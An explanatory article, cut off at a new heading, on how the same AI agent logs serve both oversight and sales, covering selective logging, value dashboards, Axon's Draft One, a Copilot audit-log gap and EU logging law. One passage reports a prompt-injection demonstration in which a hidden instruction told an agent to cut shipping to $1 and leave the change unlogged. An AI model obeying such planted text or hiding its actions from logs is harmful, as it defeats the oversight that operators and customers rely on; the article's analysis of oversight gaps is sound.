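# Conflicts of interest when the same AI telemetry serves oversight and sales

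## What is the conflict, and who has it?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks in other software, such as looking up information, sending emails or making payments. Companies that sell or run agents keep automatic records of what the agents do, and use them for both oversight and value reporting. Oversight means using the records to find failures, misuse or harm and to hold someone answerable. Value reporting means using them to show that people use the product, that it saves time or that it is worth its price. Often both draw on the same data. The company that sells the system (the vendor) usually designs the records, and the organisation that pays for it and deploys it (the buyer) has staff whose budgets depend on the purchase looking sensible. Both have a stake in what the records show, which doctors and auditors would call a conflict of interest.

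### How an action becomes a figure

Suppose a company buys an agent to handle its suppliers' invoices. The case and its numbers are invented. The agent runs 50,000 times a month, once per invoice. In each run it reads the invoice, looks for the matching purchase order, checks the amount and the supplier's bank account, and either pays or passes the invoice to a clerk. A risk reviewer uses the log of these runs to check whether the agent has paid the wrong party or the wrong sum. The team that runs the company's AI programme, which has to make the case for renewing the contract, uses the same log.

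An AI model produces a request, such as a call to payment software with a supplier number and an amount. The program around the model carries out the call and, if a developer has programmed it to, writes a line of data about what it did. Telemetry is data that a running system automatically sends out about its own activity. An audit log is a record of events kept so that someone can later check what happened, when, and who did it. One line of data can serve as both, but the standards differ. An engineer looking for slow steps may need only a sample of one run in a hundred, but a reviewer checking a particular payment will usually find nothing about it in that sample.

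*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives two sample log entries for an imagined agent that emails documents. Each lists a transaction identifier, the agent's name and version, the user it acted for, the tool it called, the recipient, a fingerprint of the attachment and the time. In the first entry, the agent also cites a permission from a separate authorization server. The second has only a confirmation from the agent's own chat window, and the server has no matching permission. An auditor would find that the second email broke the firm's rule on approvals, but a program that counts emails sent would treat the two the same.

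Next, a scheduled query counts the month's entries of one type. For example, 48,000 of 50,000 invoices might have gone through without a clerk. The dashboard multiplies this count, called a metric, by an assumed four minutes of clerk's time per invoice and shows 3,200 hours saved.

Each step loses detail. The log entry shows which bank account received the money, the metric shows only that a payment went out, and the figure in hours shows neither. That figure also credits the agent with four minutes for every invoice it paid twice. It matters what the person who chose what to leave out stood to gain, even though nobody has falsified anything and any summary has to omit something.

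The two readers of the invoice agent's log want different fields, with some overlap:

| Field | Risk reviewer | Renewal team |
|---|---|---|
| Run identifier and time | Finds a given payment again | Counts runs per month |
| Agent and model version | Ties an error to a release | Little use |
| Supplier, amount, bank account | Checks where the money went | At most the total sum handled |
| Purchase order the agent matched | Checks the grounds for paying | No use |
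| Spending limit in force, and who approved the payment | Checks the agent's authority | No use |
| Clerks' corrections, reversed payments, wrongly refused invoices | Finds failures | Lowers the figure, if anyone subtracts them |
| Run finished without a clerk | Shows which payments no person saw | The main number |
| Minutes saved per invoice, clerk's hourly rate | No use | Turns the count into hours and money |

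Failures show up in the third-from-last field, which the renewal team doesn't need for its work. The field for runs without a clerk matters to both readers, but they will interpret it in opposite ways. If there are more of these runs, one reader will see more savings and the other will see more payments that nobody looked at.

A log can fail the risk reviewer even when no sales motive is involved. OpenTelemetry is an open project that sets common formats for telemetry, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers the calls that agents make. *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader*, published by the company TinyFish, criticises the format for being suited to developers. Its fields for an agent's identifier, name and version show which software ran, but an auditor would ask who authorised the agent, under what limits, and whether the limits held. So when a real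 log has no approval field, the most likely explanation may be that engineers designed it for other engineers.

### What the term means

The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* (2009) defines a conflict of interest in medicine as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgment about a primary one. A committee of the US Institute of Medicine wrote the definition, drawing on 1993 work by the political theorist Dennis Thompson. A doctor's primary interests include the welfare of patients and the integrity of research. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends. Most of these are legitimate within limits, and the committee calls them "even desirable". Policies concentrate on money mainly because it is easier to measure and regulate than ambition.

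For an agent's log, the primary interest is an accurate account of what the agent did, including its failures, and the secondary interest is the sale or renewal.

On this definition, a conflict exists whether or not anyone gives way to it, so a vendor can have one even if all its staff are honest. The committee gave two reasons for not investigating motives, in reply to the objection that a person of good character would never let money sway them. Outsiders can rarely establish motives, because professional work consists of many small decisions that nobody could review one by one, and a serious attempt would be intrusive and slow. The committee also cites research suggesting that small gifts can influence decisions, sometimes without the recipient being aware of it. Logging also involves many small decisions, such as whether a retry counts as an error, how long to keep the full text of an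 invoice, and which chart opens first. Each choice is defensible, and the engineer who makes it may never have met a salesperson.

The committee also argued against ignoring the interests and judging only the result, because the people affected often cannot judge it, and those who can may do so only after the damage is done. Logs are harder still to judge, since a reader needs another record to check whether a log left something out.

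The committee distinguishes a conflict of interest from a conflict of obligation, in which two primary interests collide. For example, keeping the full text of every invoice helps an auditor, while deleting it protects the bank details of sole traders. Both aims are legitimate, and neither is a sales interest. In practice, outsiders can find it hard to tell the two kinds of conflict apart, because a vendor that says it drops fields to protect privacy may be sincere and may also benefit from the shorter log.

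Auditors treat the same problem as one of independence. Their ethical codes call for both independence of mind and the appearance of it, and they name the "self-review threat", the risk that people will go easy on work they did themselves. A vendor that designs the log, computes the metrics and presents the results to the customer faces this risk at each step. Financial controls rest on a similar idea. Zhao cites the common rule that one person approves a payment and another makes it, with an independent record of the approval.

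The term "conflict of interest" may not fit a software company at all. The legal scholar Marc Rodwin, in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine*, objects that the concept already had a clear and agreed meaning in law and public policy before Thompson and the Institute of Medicine tried to explain it. The standard legal cases involve someone who owes loyalty to another person, such as a trustee or a lawyer. A vendor is not a trustee, and buyers expect sellers to praise their goods. The term applies to a vendor only to the extent that it has a duty to keep an honest record. That duty can come from a contract, from a statute, or from selling the product as a means of oversight.

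### What each party wants from the log

The vendor wants renewals and larger contracts. It also wants to know about faults, because it will lose customers if its agent pays the wrong accounts. Its interests in safety and sales therefore mostly agree when the customer is bound to notice a failure, but they conflict when the customer would not find the failure without the vendor's help.

The buyer's AI programme team also has a conflict of interest, even though one would expect the buyer to be a check on the vendor. The team chose the product and has to defend its own budget. In TechTarget's *ServiceNow expands AI governance, emphasizes ROI*, which covers a May 2025 product launch, ServiceNow executive Dorit Zilbershot reported customers asking of their AI tools, "Is it really working?" Analyst Keith Kirkpatrick attributed buyers' reluctance to deploy agents to the fact that "everyone wants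 to see the guaranteed results". When the contract comes up for renewal, a team under that pressure wants a high figure for hours saved, and so does the vendor.

The buyer's risk staff need evidence about people and procedures. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, the professional association for privacy specialists, warns that teams mistake an organisational chart for oversight. The evidence it lists includes a named reviewer, the trigger for intervening, the escalation route and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. For the invoice agent, that means the clerk's name, the sum above which the agent must stop, whom the clerk calls, and a record of what everyone did when a payment went astray. Risk staff also have a stake in the outcome, because if they approved the agent, they may not want to find later that they should have refused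 it.

An auditor wants to test specific claims against records, and so cares a good deal about who wrote them. Zhao takes two tests from auditing standards: occurrence (the recorded events happened) and completeness (every relevant event was recorded). Completeness is hard to test with agents because, by default, the agent writes its own log and nothing else records each action. The invoice agent is a relatively easy case because an auditor can compare its log with the bank's own list of payments, though that list doesn't include invoices the agent wrongly refused to pay.

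Regulators want records they can demand and rely on after an incident. People affected by the system, such as a supplier awaiting payment, want to see the entry about their own case and have a way to contest it. They usually have no copy of the log and had no say in what went into it.

Of these six, the vendor and the programme team have the clearest conflict of interest, because each can influence the record or its summary and each benefits from a favourable figure.

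### Products that serve both uses

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use to run IT support and other internal work. It also sells AI agents, and since 2025 it has sold a product for supervising agents from any vendor. ServiceNow's *AI Control Tower* page describes a central hub to "discover, secure, govern, observe, and measure" a company's AI. Risk and security leaders get tools for assessing risks and maintaining "audit-ready governance". Chief AI officers get figures on return on investment, to "demonstrate tangible value". The company advertises the combination as a "single source of truth" for every AI asset, and a buyer may well prefer one inventory to two that disagree.

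The oversight function is substantial. *Your company's AI could delete everything in 9 seconds* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a demonstration in May in which an attacker used a hidden instruction to tell an agent to set shipping to $1 and not log the change. The operator revoked the agent's permissions with one button and traced what it had touched. *ServiceNow adds AI agent controls and employee automation tools* (Gillin, 2026) reports that in October ServiceNow added signed credentials that limit what an agent may do. In ServiceNow's demonstration, an agent paid an $18 refund by itself, but the system blocked a $40 refund because it exceeded the threshold for human review. The same release added cost tracking that links consumption and quality to business value.

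ServiceNow has separate screens for measuring value. Its *Value tab in AI Control Tower* (2026) lists estimated productivity gains in hours, numbers of users and the top five systems by value. Since March 2026 it has counted only "managed" assets, those that the customer has formally brought under the product's control. That rule could help oversight, because a team that wants credit for an agent has to register it first. ServiceNow's *AI Admin Center Business Value dashboard (Next Experience UI)* (2026) is a good guide to what people want to know when they measure value. Its configuration table gives each asset's type, name, status, execution count, average minutes saved, hourly rate, total time saved and total cost saved, but has no column for errors or reversals, which a customer would have to look up elsewhere.

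According to ServiceNow's *Edit a value template* (2026), changing the formula used to calculate an asset's value requires the role of "AI steward". The editor can preview the new formula on the past 30 days of data and then publish it "if you're satisfied with the output". Ashley Snyder, in a guide on ServiceNow's website, describes the AI steward as the central governance role, which approves AI systems and manages risk assessments. The same role can therefore approve an agent, manage its risk assessments and choose how to calculate its value after seeing the result. A customer can divide this work among several people, and the software preserves the historical data that goes with the old formula. This arrangement closely fits the Institute of Medicine's definition of a conflict of interest, though it is not evidence that any customer has manipulated a figure.

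ServiceNow's position also depends on whose agent its product supervises. ServiceNow builds and monitors its own agents and supplies the estimate of the hours they save, whereas it has no sale of the agent to protect when another vendor makes it. In both cases, ServiceNow still has to persuade customers to renew the supervising product. Lichtenberg reports that ServiceNow offered the product free for one year, at a stated value of $2 million, after which customers must decide whether to pay.

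Other sellers link audit and sales openly. Meo Advisors' *AI Agent Audit Trail Best Practices for Enterprise Security & Governance* (2026), a marketing page, calls audit trails the "proof layer" that guarantees a measurable return and makes pay-for-performance contracts possible. It also sensibly insists on tamper-evident logs and independently verifiable outcomes, but under such a contract the log becomes the basis for billing. The page proposes measuring, among other things, how often an agent escalates exceptions to people. If the invoice agent's vendor earned a fee for each invoice processed without a clerk, it would lose that fee with every escalation, even when the agent was right to stop.

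### What EU law requires of the logs

The EU's AI Act is the main statute that might require honest record-keeping. Its logging rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include AI for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring (Annex III) and AI in products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices (Annex I). An agent that pays companies' invoices would probably fall outside both groups, so the contract and ordinary accounting rules would govern its log.

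According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, systems inside the category must technically allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The log has to cover events relevant to spotting risks or substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring in use. The Act's "provider" and "deployer" correspond roughly to vendor and buyer. Only certain remote biometric identification systems have a list of minimum fields, including the start and end of each use and the identity of the people who verified the result.

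Article 19 of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page shows the same minimum for deployers. Deployers must also monitor the system, report serious incidents, cooperate with authorities, and tell people when an Annex III system makes or assists a decision about them. Article 26 does not give those people access to the log.

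None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, citing late technical standards among the reasons. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Under the amendment, operators that the Commission's AI Office supervises directly can also be fined for answering its requests with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

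None of the three articles addresses commercial use of the logs. They neither forbid a vendor to use the entries in a sales case nor require it to disclose that work or keep it separate from oversight. Data protection law may limit what a vendor can do where entries contain personal data. The articles involve sales material only indirectly, because the level of traceability must suit the system's "intended purpose". According to a definition shown beside the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page, a provider sets that purpose partly through its promotional and sales statements. A bolder sales claim could therefore, in principle, increase the logging required.

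Zhao also finds that Article 12 requires recording but does not specify which records would settle a given claim or who should write them. Standards may specify some of this. In September 2026, an international standard on AI logging was at the final-draft stage and a European one was awaiting approval. Until they are in place, the vendor largely decides which events count as relevant.

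## How can a sales motive shape what gets logged?

Selective logging means recording, keeping or showing some kinds of event and not others, whether or not anyone intends to mislead. All logging is somewhat selective, because a complete record of a busy AI system would cost a lot and contain a great deal of personal data. The vendor usually makes these choices long before there is an incident to investigate. Even a log with integrity, meaning that every entry is exactly as the system wrote it, can lack the entries an investigator needs.

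### Where a record can go missing

An investigator can read about an event only if a developer has written code to record it and several later decisions keep that record available. At each step, a sales motive favours a choice that someone could also make for an innocent reason.

| Decision | What a sales motive would favour | An innocent reason for the same choice |
|---|---|---|
| Which events to record | Completed tasks and active users, ahead of refusals, reversals and complaints | Engineers begin with what they need for debugging |
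| Which fields to keep | Counts and times, without the content that would reveal a mistake | Content often includes personal data |
| How much to sample | A rate that gives accurate totals cheaply | Full logging of a busy system is expensive |
| How long to keep entries | Long life for monthly totals, short life for single entries | Privacy rules and storage bills both favour deletion |
| Who may see the log, and at what price | Free charts of adoption, with detailed logs on the dearer licence | Detailed logs cost more to store and search |
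| Whether to disclose gaps | A quiet repair | Early notice can help attackers |

Sampling is probably the least obvious of these. Suppose the invoice agent finishes 48,000 of its 50,000 runs in a month without a clerk and pays the wrong account in ten, and the vendor keeps a random one run in a hundred. From about 500 sampled runs, the renewal team can estimate the 48,000 to within about 900 at 95% confidence, which is good enough for a chart of hours saved. But the chance that the sample contains any of the ten bad payments is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or just under 10%. An engineer could instead keep every run that ends in an error and sample the rest, but that only catches errors the software detects, and the software would record a payment to the wrong account as a success.

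Retention rules can have a similar effect. If a vendor deletes individual log entries after 90 days but keeps monthly totals, it can still show a full year of growth when the contract comes up for renewal. But if a supplier complains about something that happened five months earlier, the risk reviewer can't look it up because the entries have been deleted.

The sales motive can favour more logging. Banks and hospitals pay for audit features, so a vendor that wants their business has a reason to build good ones. The conflict of interest arises when the people who would use a record aren't the ones paying for the product.

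### Police reports without a first draft

Axon makes the Taser stun gun and sells body cameras to police forces. Since 2024 it has also sold Draft One, a program that drafts police reports. The software transcribes the audio from an officer's camera, and a language model turns the transcript into a narrative with bracketed gaps for details that nobody said aloud. *AI Witness* (Kelley, 2025) identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-4o. The officer fills the gaps, corrects mistakes, signs a statement that they have reviewed the text, and pastes it into the department's records system. The version Axon sold until late 2025 did not keep the AI's draft after that.

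Kelley watched a demonstration in Arvada, Colorado, in which an intern reported a stolen car. The intern spelled out her surname as Martines, but the model's draft had "Martinez", and it changed her vape pen to a "bank pen". The officer caught both mistakes, but once he closed the window there would have been no record that the model had made them. If he had missed them, they would have stayed in the report with no record of who or what had made them.

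EFF, an American group that campaigns for digital civil liberties, investigated Draft One in July 2025 using public records, manuals and marketing material. It found that a department could export two kinds of log, one for each report and one for each user. The Draft One entries in both showed that an officer had requested a draft or signed the statement, and the user log also showed changes to the settings. EFF opposes AI-written police reports, which is a reason for some caution about its conclusion that Axon built the tool to avoid accountability. But its main facts come from Axon's own manuals, emails and staff.

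At a public roundtable about the product, someone asked one of those staff, Axon's senior principal product manager for generative AI, whether a reader could later tell which parts of a report the AI had suggested. He replied that Axon did not store the original draft, "by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for customers and attorneys' offices. He added that they need not worry about extra copies. A colleague compared the draft to the versions an officer goes through in a word processor, which nobody has to save. EFF answered that those versions all come from one person, whereas a Draft One report has two sources, and the draft is the only record of what the AI contributed. EFF's argument is stronger, because a court deciding whether the suspect really made "a threatening gesture" will want to know whether the officer saw it or a language model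 inferred it from the audio.

The product manager's remark is unusually direct evidence of why a vendor left something out. It shows Axon sparing its customers a burden, which is ordinary good service and also a selling point. It doesn't show that Axon wanted to hide errors. But the customers were police departments, and the people most likely to want the draft were defendants, who are not Axon's customers.

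Axon could also find records that its customers could not easily find themselves. In August 2024 a Politico journalist asked the police department in Frederick, Colorado, for reports written with Draft One, and the department struggled to find them. An Axon representative wrote that the product had no filter for such reports, so staff would have to search each user's audit trail. The representative added that "this wasn't a scenario we anticipated needing to make easy". Axon then produced the list itself, which it could do because it kept an internal record of Draft One reports. A few days later it sent the department code for producing such lists in future.

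Other departments had mixed results. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF they could not produce a list. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 reports from about four months, because it required a disclosure sentence in each report and could search for the words "Draft One". EFF concluded that Axon's software could not export a list of all Draft One reports or users. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2025) lists usage reports in its contents, so either EFF missed the feature or Axon added it later that year. By 2026, administrators could run a report on all users.

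In its *Detailed Explanation of Use Case* (2025), Axon told agencies in a data-sharing programme that it would compare drafts with final reports to learn how accurate Draft One was. A language model would remove personal details and summarise the officer's changes, and no Axon employee would look at the original data. Axon would keep the summaries for up to seven years and de-identified insights indefinitely, even if the agency withdrew. Axon doesn't say there that it kept the drafts themselves, so the document doesn't contradict the product manager. But it shows that Axon regarded officers' corrections as good evidence of quality. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, had refused to accept AI-written narratives partly because, as Kelley reports, the tool kept no draft and did not track its error rate.

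Axon's critics asked which sentences in a report the AI wrote, but Axon's reply mostly addresses whether an officer used AI. Axon says its safeguards make use of the tool "visible at every stage". In a written response to an inquiry, it said they let agencies, officers and the public understand when and how AI helps to write a report. On a product page, Axon sold the event history under the heading "Auditable" and said it supported transparency "without storing the draft itself". The claim of visibility has some merit, because the log links each draft to a named officer and records the type of incident the officer entered. A supervisor can therefore see if someone changed "arrest made" to "no arrest" to get round a department's block. When engineers found a bug that had let officers skip a safeguard at least three times, Axon told the Frederick department.

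### California requires the draft

California's legislature addressed the second question in SB 524. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 10 October 2025, as Police1 reported, and it took effect at the start of 2026. The full text is in AGORA's collection of AI laws, under the title *California SB 524*. The law requires police reports written wholly or partly with AI to disclose this and name the program. The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report, along with an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which footage it drew on. The draft does not count as the officer's statement, which gives officers one less reason to worry about it being kept.

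The bill's supporters disagreed about how much would have to change. The California Public Defenders Association says in *SB 524* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, that Draft One could already do everything the bill asked once its settings were adjusted. EFF, which also supported the bill, wrote after the signing that departments would have to get Axon to change the product, save the drafts themselves, or stop using it. The product manager's own account supports EFF, at least on saving drafts.

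The law also bars the vendor from sharing, selling or otherwise using the information that an agency supplies for AI processing, except for the agency's purposes or under a court order. The committee proposed this clause to protect privacy. It feared that vendors might one day use body-camera data for things like facial recognition, though it had no evidence that report-writing tools did so. The enacted version also lets vendors access processed data for troubleshooting, bias mitigation, accuracy improvement or "system refinement", which the wording the committee published in July did not.

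That allowance seems to permit comparisons like Axon's edit analysis. It is sensible, since vendors need to study errors to fix them, but the law doesn't require the vendor to share what it learns with the agency or a court. It is also unclear whether a vendor could quote an accuracy figure from such work in a sales pitch. Counts of how many officers use the tool probably fall outside the clause, because the agency did not supply them for processing.

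Axon responded with a feature that keeps original drafts. It scheduled the feature for December 2025 and described it as support for new legislation. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), revised in May, the setting is off by default to avoid storing drafts before an organisation has updated its policies or retention schedules. That is a fair concern, since public bodies have rules about what they keep, and a department can't easily get rid of drafts it didn't want. The software deletes them only along with the evidence they came from, or when a department expunges a report or redacts it under a partial seal, and it keeps some drafts indefinitely. But a Californian department that forgets to switch the feature on permanently loses drafts that the law obliges it to keep. In states without such a law, any department that never opens the settings page won't keep its original drafts.

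With the feature on, Axon saves the first version the officer reviews, before any editing. It does not save intermediate edits, but anyone with both the draft and the final report can work out the total change. A newer function creates a harder problem because it lets officers type or dictate extra details before the AI writes anything. The log shows that an officer added details but not what they were. If the first draft contains a false statement that isn't in the camera's audio, a reader can't tell whether it came from the model or the officer. SB 524 defines a first draft as text "produced solely by artificial intelligence", which fits poorly when part of the content came from the officer's notes.

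Axon also lets departments decide whether to use a setting that plants absurd sentences in a draft, such as one about a spy network of trained squirrels, and blocks the report until the officer removes them. Kelley found that Arvada and Westminster had switched it off, while Frederick and Wheat Ridge used it.

### The gap in Copilot's audit log

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can find and summarise files in an organisation's Microsoft account. When it reads a file for someone, the audit log should identify that file. On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman, of the security training company Pistachio, noticed that sometimes the log didn't. He found the gap by chance while testing a Pistachio feature that relied on the log, which suggests that ordinary use had produced incomplete entries in other organisations.

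Korman reported the flaw at once and describes what happened next in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*. On 2 August, Microsoft told him that a full fix would arrive on 17 August and that he could publish from 18 August. On 14 August, it said it had no plans to inform customers. He also learned that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had found and disclosed the problem a year earlier.

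Microsoft gave two reasons for not assigning a CVE, the public catalogue number that lets organisations look up a security flaw. It first said that it issues CVEs when customers must act to protect themselves, and that this fix would reach Copilot automatically. It then said it had rated the flaw "important", below the "critical" rating that would require a CVE. Korman accepts that the second reason matched Microsoft's policy, though he thinks the policy is wrong.

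The first reason would be a good one for many bugs, but it is weaker for a log because the repair corrects only new entries. A hospital that had used the July log to check who read a patient's file would still have the wrong answer in September and no reason to doubt it. Microsoft may not have been able to restore the missing details, but it could have told customers which period to treat with caution.

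Accounts differ slightly on what was missing. Korman describes the log as empty in these cases, while *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records*, from Office 365 for IT Pros, describes an entry without the file's name. The same site tested the fix and found the file details in place. In *AI assistant*, heise online wrote that Copilot had "falsified" access logs for months, which implies more intent than anyone has shown.

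On 15 August, the day after the call with Korman, Microsoft published *MC1136041* (2025), a notice to administrators about new figures on how intensively people use Copilot Chat. Different teams presumably handle product notices and security flaws, so the timing isn't evidence of a sales motive. But the notice shows that Microsoft had a way to reach customers, so difficulty in contacting them can't explain its silence about the flaw.

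Other parts of Microsoft's logging were also incomplete that year. In October, Microsoft's *MC1169075* (2025) announced that administrators' actions on Copilot agents, such as deploying or updating one, would begin to appear in the audit log. Researchers at Datadog Security Labs, whose parent company sells monitoring software, found that some actions in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, produced no log entries even though Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged. A careful buyer is less likely to ask about a gap like this than about an event the documentation leaves out, because there is little reason to check an event the vendor says it logs.

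### When the useful log cost extra

A case from before most companies used AI agents shows what can happen when a vendor charges for logs. In May and June 2023, a hacking group that investigators linked to the Chinese government, and that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, broke into email accounts at 22 organisations. It used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge the tokens that prove a user's identity. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

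The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry, describes how the State Department detected the intrusion, which Microsoft had not noticed. The department's security staff had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to detect odd patterns in a log of access to mailboxes. They had this log only because the department had bought a premium licence. The rule had raised false alarms before, and the activity it flagged on 16 June could have been normal, but the staff followed it up and called Microsoft.

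The commercial motive in this case is clear from Microsoft's published price list, which showed customers what each licence included. Security Magazine's *CISA and Microsoft partner to expand access to logging capabilities* (2023) reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had for several years identified important security logs that cost extra on the basic licence. A customer can't know which logs it will need until after an intrusion, and the intrusion may be the vendor's fault, as it was here. There is a case for charging, since storage costs money and revenue gives a vendor a reason to build better logs. But the Board wrote that selling detailed logging as a paid package "should stop" and that security logs should be a core part of cloud services.

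By then Microsoft had already changed course. In July 2023 it promised, in *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility*, to give standard customers the email-access log and more than 30 other types of log data at no extra cost, starting in September. It also doubled their default retention from 90 to 180 days. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins broadening free cloud logging capabilities*, all US federal agencies using the service later got the expanded logs regardless of licence, after some had tested them for six months. Customers who pay for the premium service still get longer retention (one year by default, extendable to ten), broader export and faster automated access.

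Retention may matter as much as the type of log. After the intrusion, Microsoft advised customers to examine their logs from April 2021 to June 2023. Wes Miller, an analyst at Directions on Microsoft (2023), noted that by then customers on the cheaper E3 licence could look back only to June 2023, and those on the more expensive E5 licence only to September 2022. Only customers who had set up advanced auditing, or sent their logs elsewhere, before April 2021 would have logs for the whole period. Even under the new 180-day default, a standard customer's logs would have fallen about two years short.

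The Cyber Safety Review Board found that Microsoft itself also lacked the logs or other forensic data to establish how or when the group had stolen the key. Microsoft nevertheless said in a September 2023 post that the key had probably leaked through a file saved when a system crashed. It soon found that it had no evidence of the key in any such file, but it did not correct the post until 12 March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. Microsoft had told the Board that the errors were "not material". The Board disagreed, because customers who believed that Microsoft had found the cause could not properly judge their own risk.

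### Telling motive from neglect and good reasons

An outsider can't tell from a missing log entry alone whether someone left it out to help sales, forgot to record it, or deleted it for a legitimate reason. To find out, they have to look at other evidence.

Reasons written down during the design are the most direct evidence of motive. Engineers' tickets and planning documents may show that someone asked for an error field and a manager rejected it, and why. The public has something close to this in the Draft One case. Axon deliberately left out the draft to reduce its customers' legal exposure, but the poor search function looks more like neglect, since the representative wrote in an email that nobody had expected to need it.

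If privacy is the real reason for deleting data, the vendor should also give it up or keep only a version that protects people. Privacy doesn't easily explain Axon's missing list of reports, because Axon tracked the reports internally and gave the list to its customer as soon as someone asked. Axon showed more restraint in its edit analysis, where it removed personal details first. That analysis also suggests that Axon could have offered agencies something between a full draft and nothing.

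Vendors and buyers can support a claim about cost with figures. A long Draft One narrative runs to about 800 words, or roughly five kilobytes of plain text. All of Palm Beach County's roughly 3,000 reports would need about 15 megabytes, the size of a few phone photographs, on systems that already hold the video. So storage can't be much of an obstacle to keeping drafts. The cost of handling them is a more plausible one. The Peace Officers Research Association of California, which opposed SB 524, cited officers' time, training and administration as well as storage. Drafts also add to what a records office must search, redact and release.

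The wish to limit legal exposure is the hardest reason to judge, because it is often both legitimate and self-serving. Office 365 for IT Pros reports a law firm's warning that fuller Copilot records could widen the search for evidence in a lawsuit, since the other side might demand every file the assistant had opened. A company may reasonably want to avoid that expense. The police association worried that defence lawyers would use the disclosure to attack officers' credibility, and that honest slips in keeping drafts would look like misconduct. Both fears are understandable, but the first is partly an objection to letting a court examine the evidence. Whether limiting exposure is acceptable depends on who loses the record. It is harder to justify when a police force deletes part of the origin of a criminal charge than when a business keeps fewer notes of its own meetings.

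The pattern of gaps in a log is another clue to the vendor's motive, if there is an independent record to compare it with. A reviewer of the invoice agent could take 100 normal payments and 100 reversed ones from the bank's list and look for each in the vendor's log. If 95 of the normal payments have complete entries but only 60 of the reversed ones do, the log is selective in the vendor's favour. That wouldn't prove intent, because the crash that spoiled a payment may also have stopped the program from writing its entry. But gaps caused by carelessness should sometimes hurt the vendor too. Microsoft was itself hurt by the missing evidence about its stolen key, so neglect or cost-saving is a more likely explanation there than a sales motive.

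What a vendor did after learning of a gap is usually easier to establish than its state of mind before. The Copilot gap looks like a programming fault, but people who knew that customers relied on the log then decided to keep quiet about it. To tell whether sales had any part in that decision, an investigator would need to see the internal discussion before the call of 14 August and find out whether anyone from the product or sales side took part.

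## How do usage logs become claims about time and money saved?

Most claims that an AI product saves time come from multiplying a count of logged events by a value someone has assigned to each event, such as ten minutes of a clerk's time. The count is usually about right, apart from the kinds of gap described above. The value per event may come from an employee's guess, a small study or a contract, and it can be badly wrong even when the log is perfect.

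### One formula, and who fills it in

Oracle sells finance and staff-records software to large organisations, along with tools for building AI agents. Its guide *The Business Value Dashboard* (June 2026) gives the formula as "number of relevant events × estimated value per event". ServiceNow's dashboard works in much the same way. Oracle calls the result return on investment (ROI), but its formula leaves out what the customer spends, so a customer could double its spending on agents without changing the figure.

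The software counts the events automatically and leaves out test runs. The person who creates the agent has to enter the minutes saved per use and can add a dollar amount. Authorised users can change these estimates at any time, and the dashboard recalculates within five minutes. The guide has no instruction to time the work, and it doesn't mention keeping a record of earlier estimates.

Estimates of time saved are better when people can correct them. Oracle tells customers to treat the first values as hypotheses and compare them with experience, and it warns that initial projections otherwise "calcify into fiction". But the dashboard also lists the top agents by time and cost saved, so an agent's creator has a reason to guess high. The guide says finance chiefs will get a view grounded in "actual usage rather than vendor projections". The usage count fits that description, but the minutes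 saved are still a projection, now made by one of the customer's own staff.

Oracle has not yet built the feature that would help most, which is separating runs that succeeded from those in which a person had to step in. The feature is on its roadmap, and Oracle says it would show "actual (not theoretical) savings". In the June 2026 version, a run that a clerk had to redo from scratch counted the same as one that worked. The roadmap also includes a language model that would read an agent's description and suggest how many minutes the agent saves, before anyone has measured the time saved.

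### The invoice agent with its failures counted

In the guide's example, a company with 50,000 uses a month, each saving ten minutes, could free up more than 100,000 hours a year, though the figures multiply to exactly 100,000. The invoice agent also runs 50,000 times a month, so Oracle's ten minutes can replace the four assumed earlier. Suppose 30% of its runs fail, and a clerk spends 15 minutes finding and repairing each failure.

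| | Runs per month | Minutes saved per run | Hours saved per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard figure, all runs | 50,000 | 10 | 100,000 |
| Runs that worked | 35,000 | 10 | 70,000 |
| Runs that failed | 15,000 | −15 | −45,000 |
| Net saving | 50,000 | 2.5 on average | 25,000 |

The dashboard would show four times the real saving. In general, if a fraction *f* of runs fail, each success saves *s* minutes and each failure loses *c* minutes, the net saving per run is (1 − *f*)*s* − *fc*. It falls to zero when *f* = *s*/(*s* + *c*), which here is 40%. Under the earlier assumption of four minutes saved per invoice, the break-even point drops to 21%. At a 30% failure rate, the company would then lose 17,000 hours a year by using the agent, while the dashboard showed 40,000 hours saved.

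A failure rate of 30% is high for paying invoices, and I chose it only to make the gap visible.

At a rate of 2%, the net saving would be 95,000 hours and the simple formula would be nearly right. The correction matters most for agents that often need help, which are the ones a risk reviewer worries about. Some losses also don't show up in hours. A clerk may spend 15 minutes on a payment that went to a fraudster, but the company may never get the money back.

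Converting saved hours into money also assumes that the company benefits from the freed time. Saving a clerk ten minutes is worth ten minutes' pay only if the clerk does something useful with the time or the company needs fewer clerks.

### Microsoft's assisted hours

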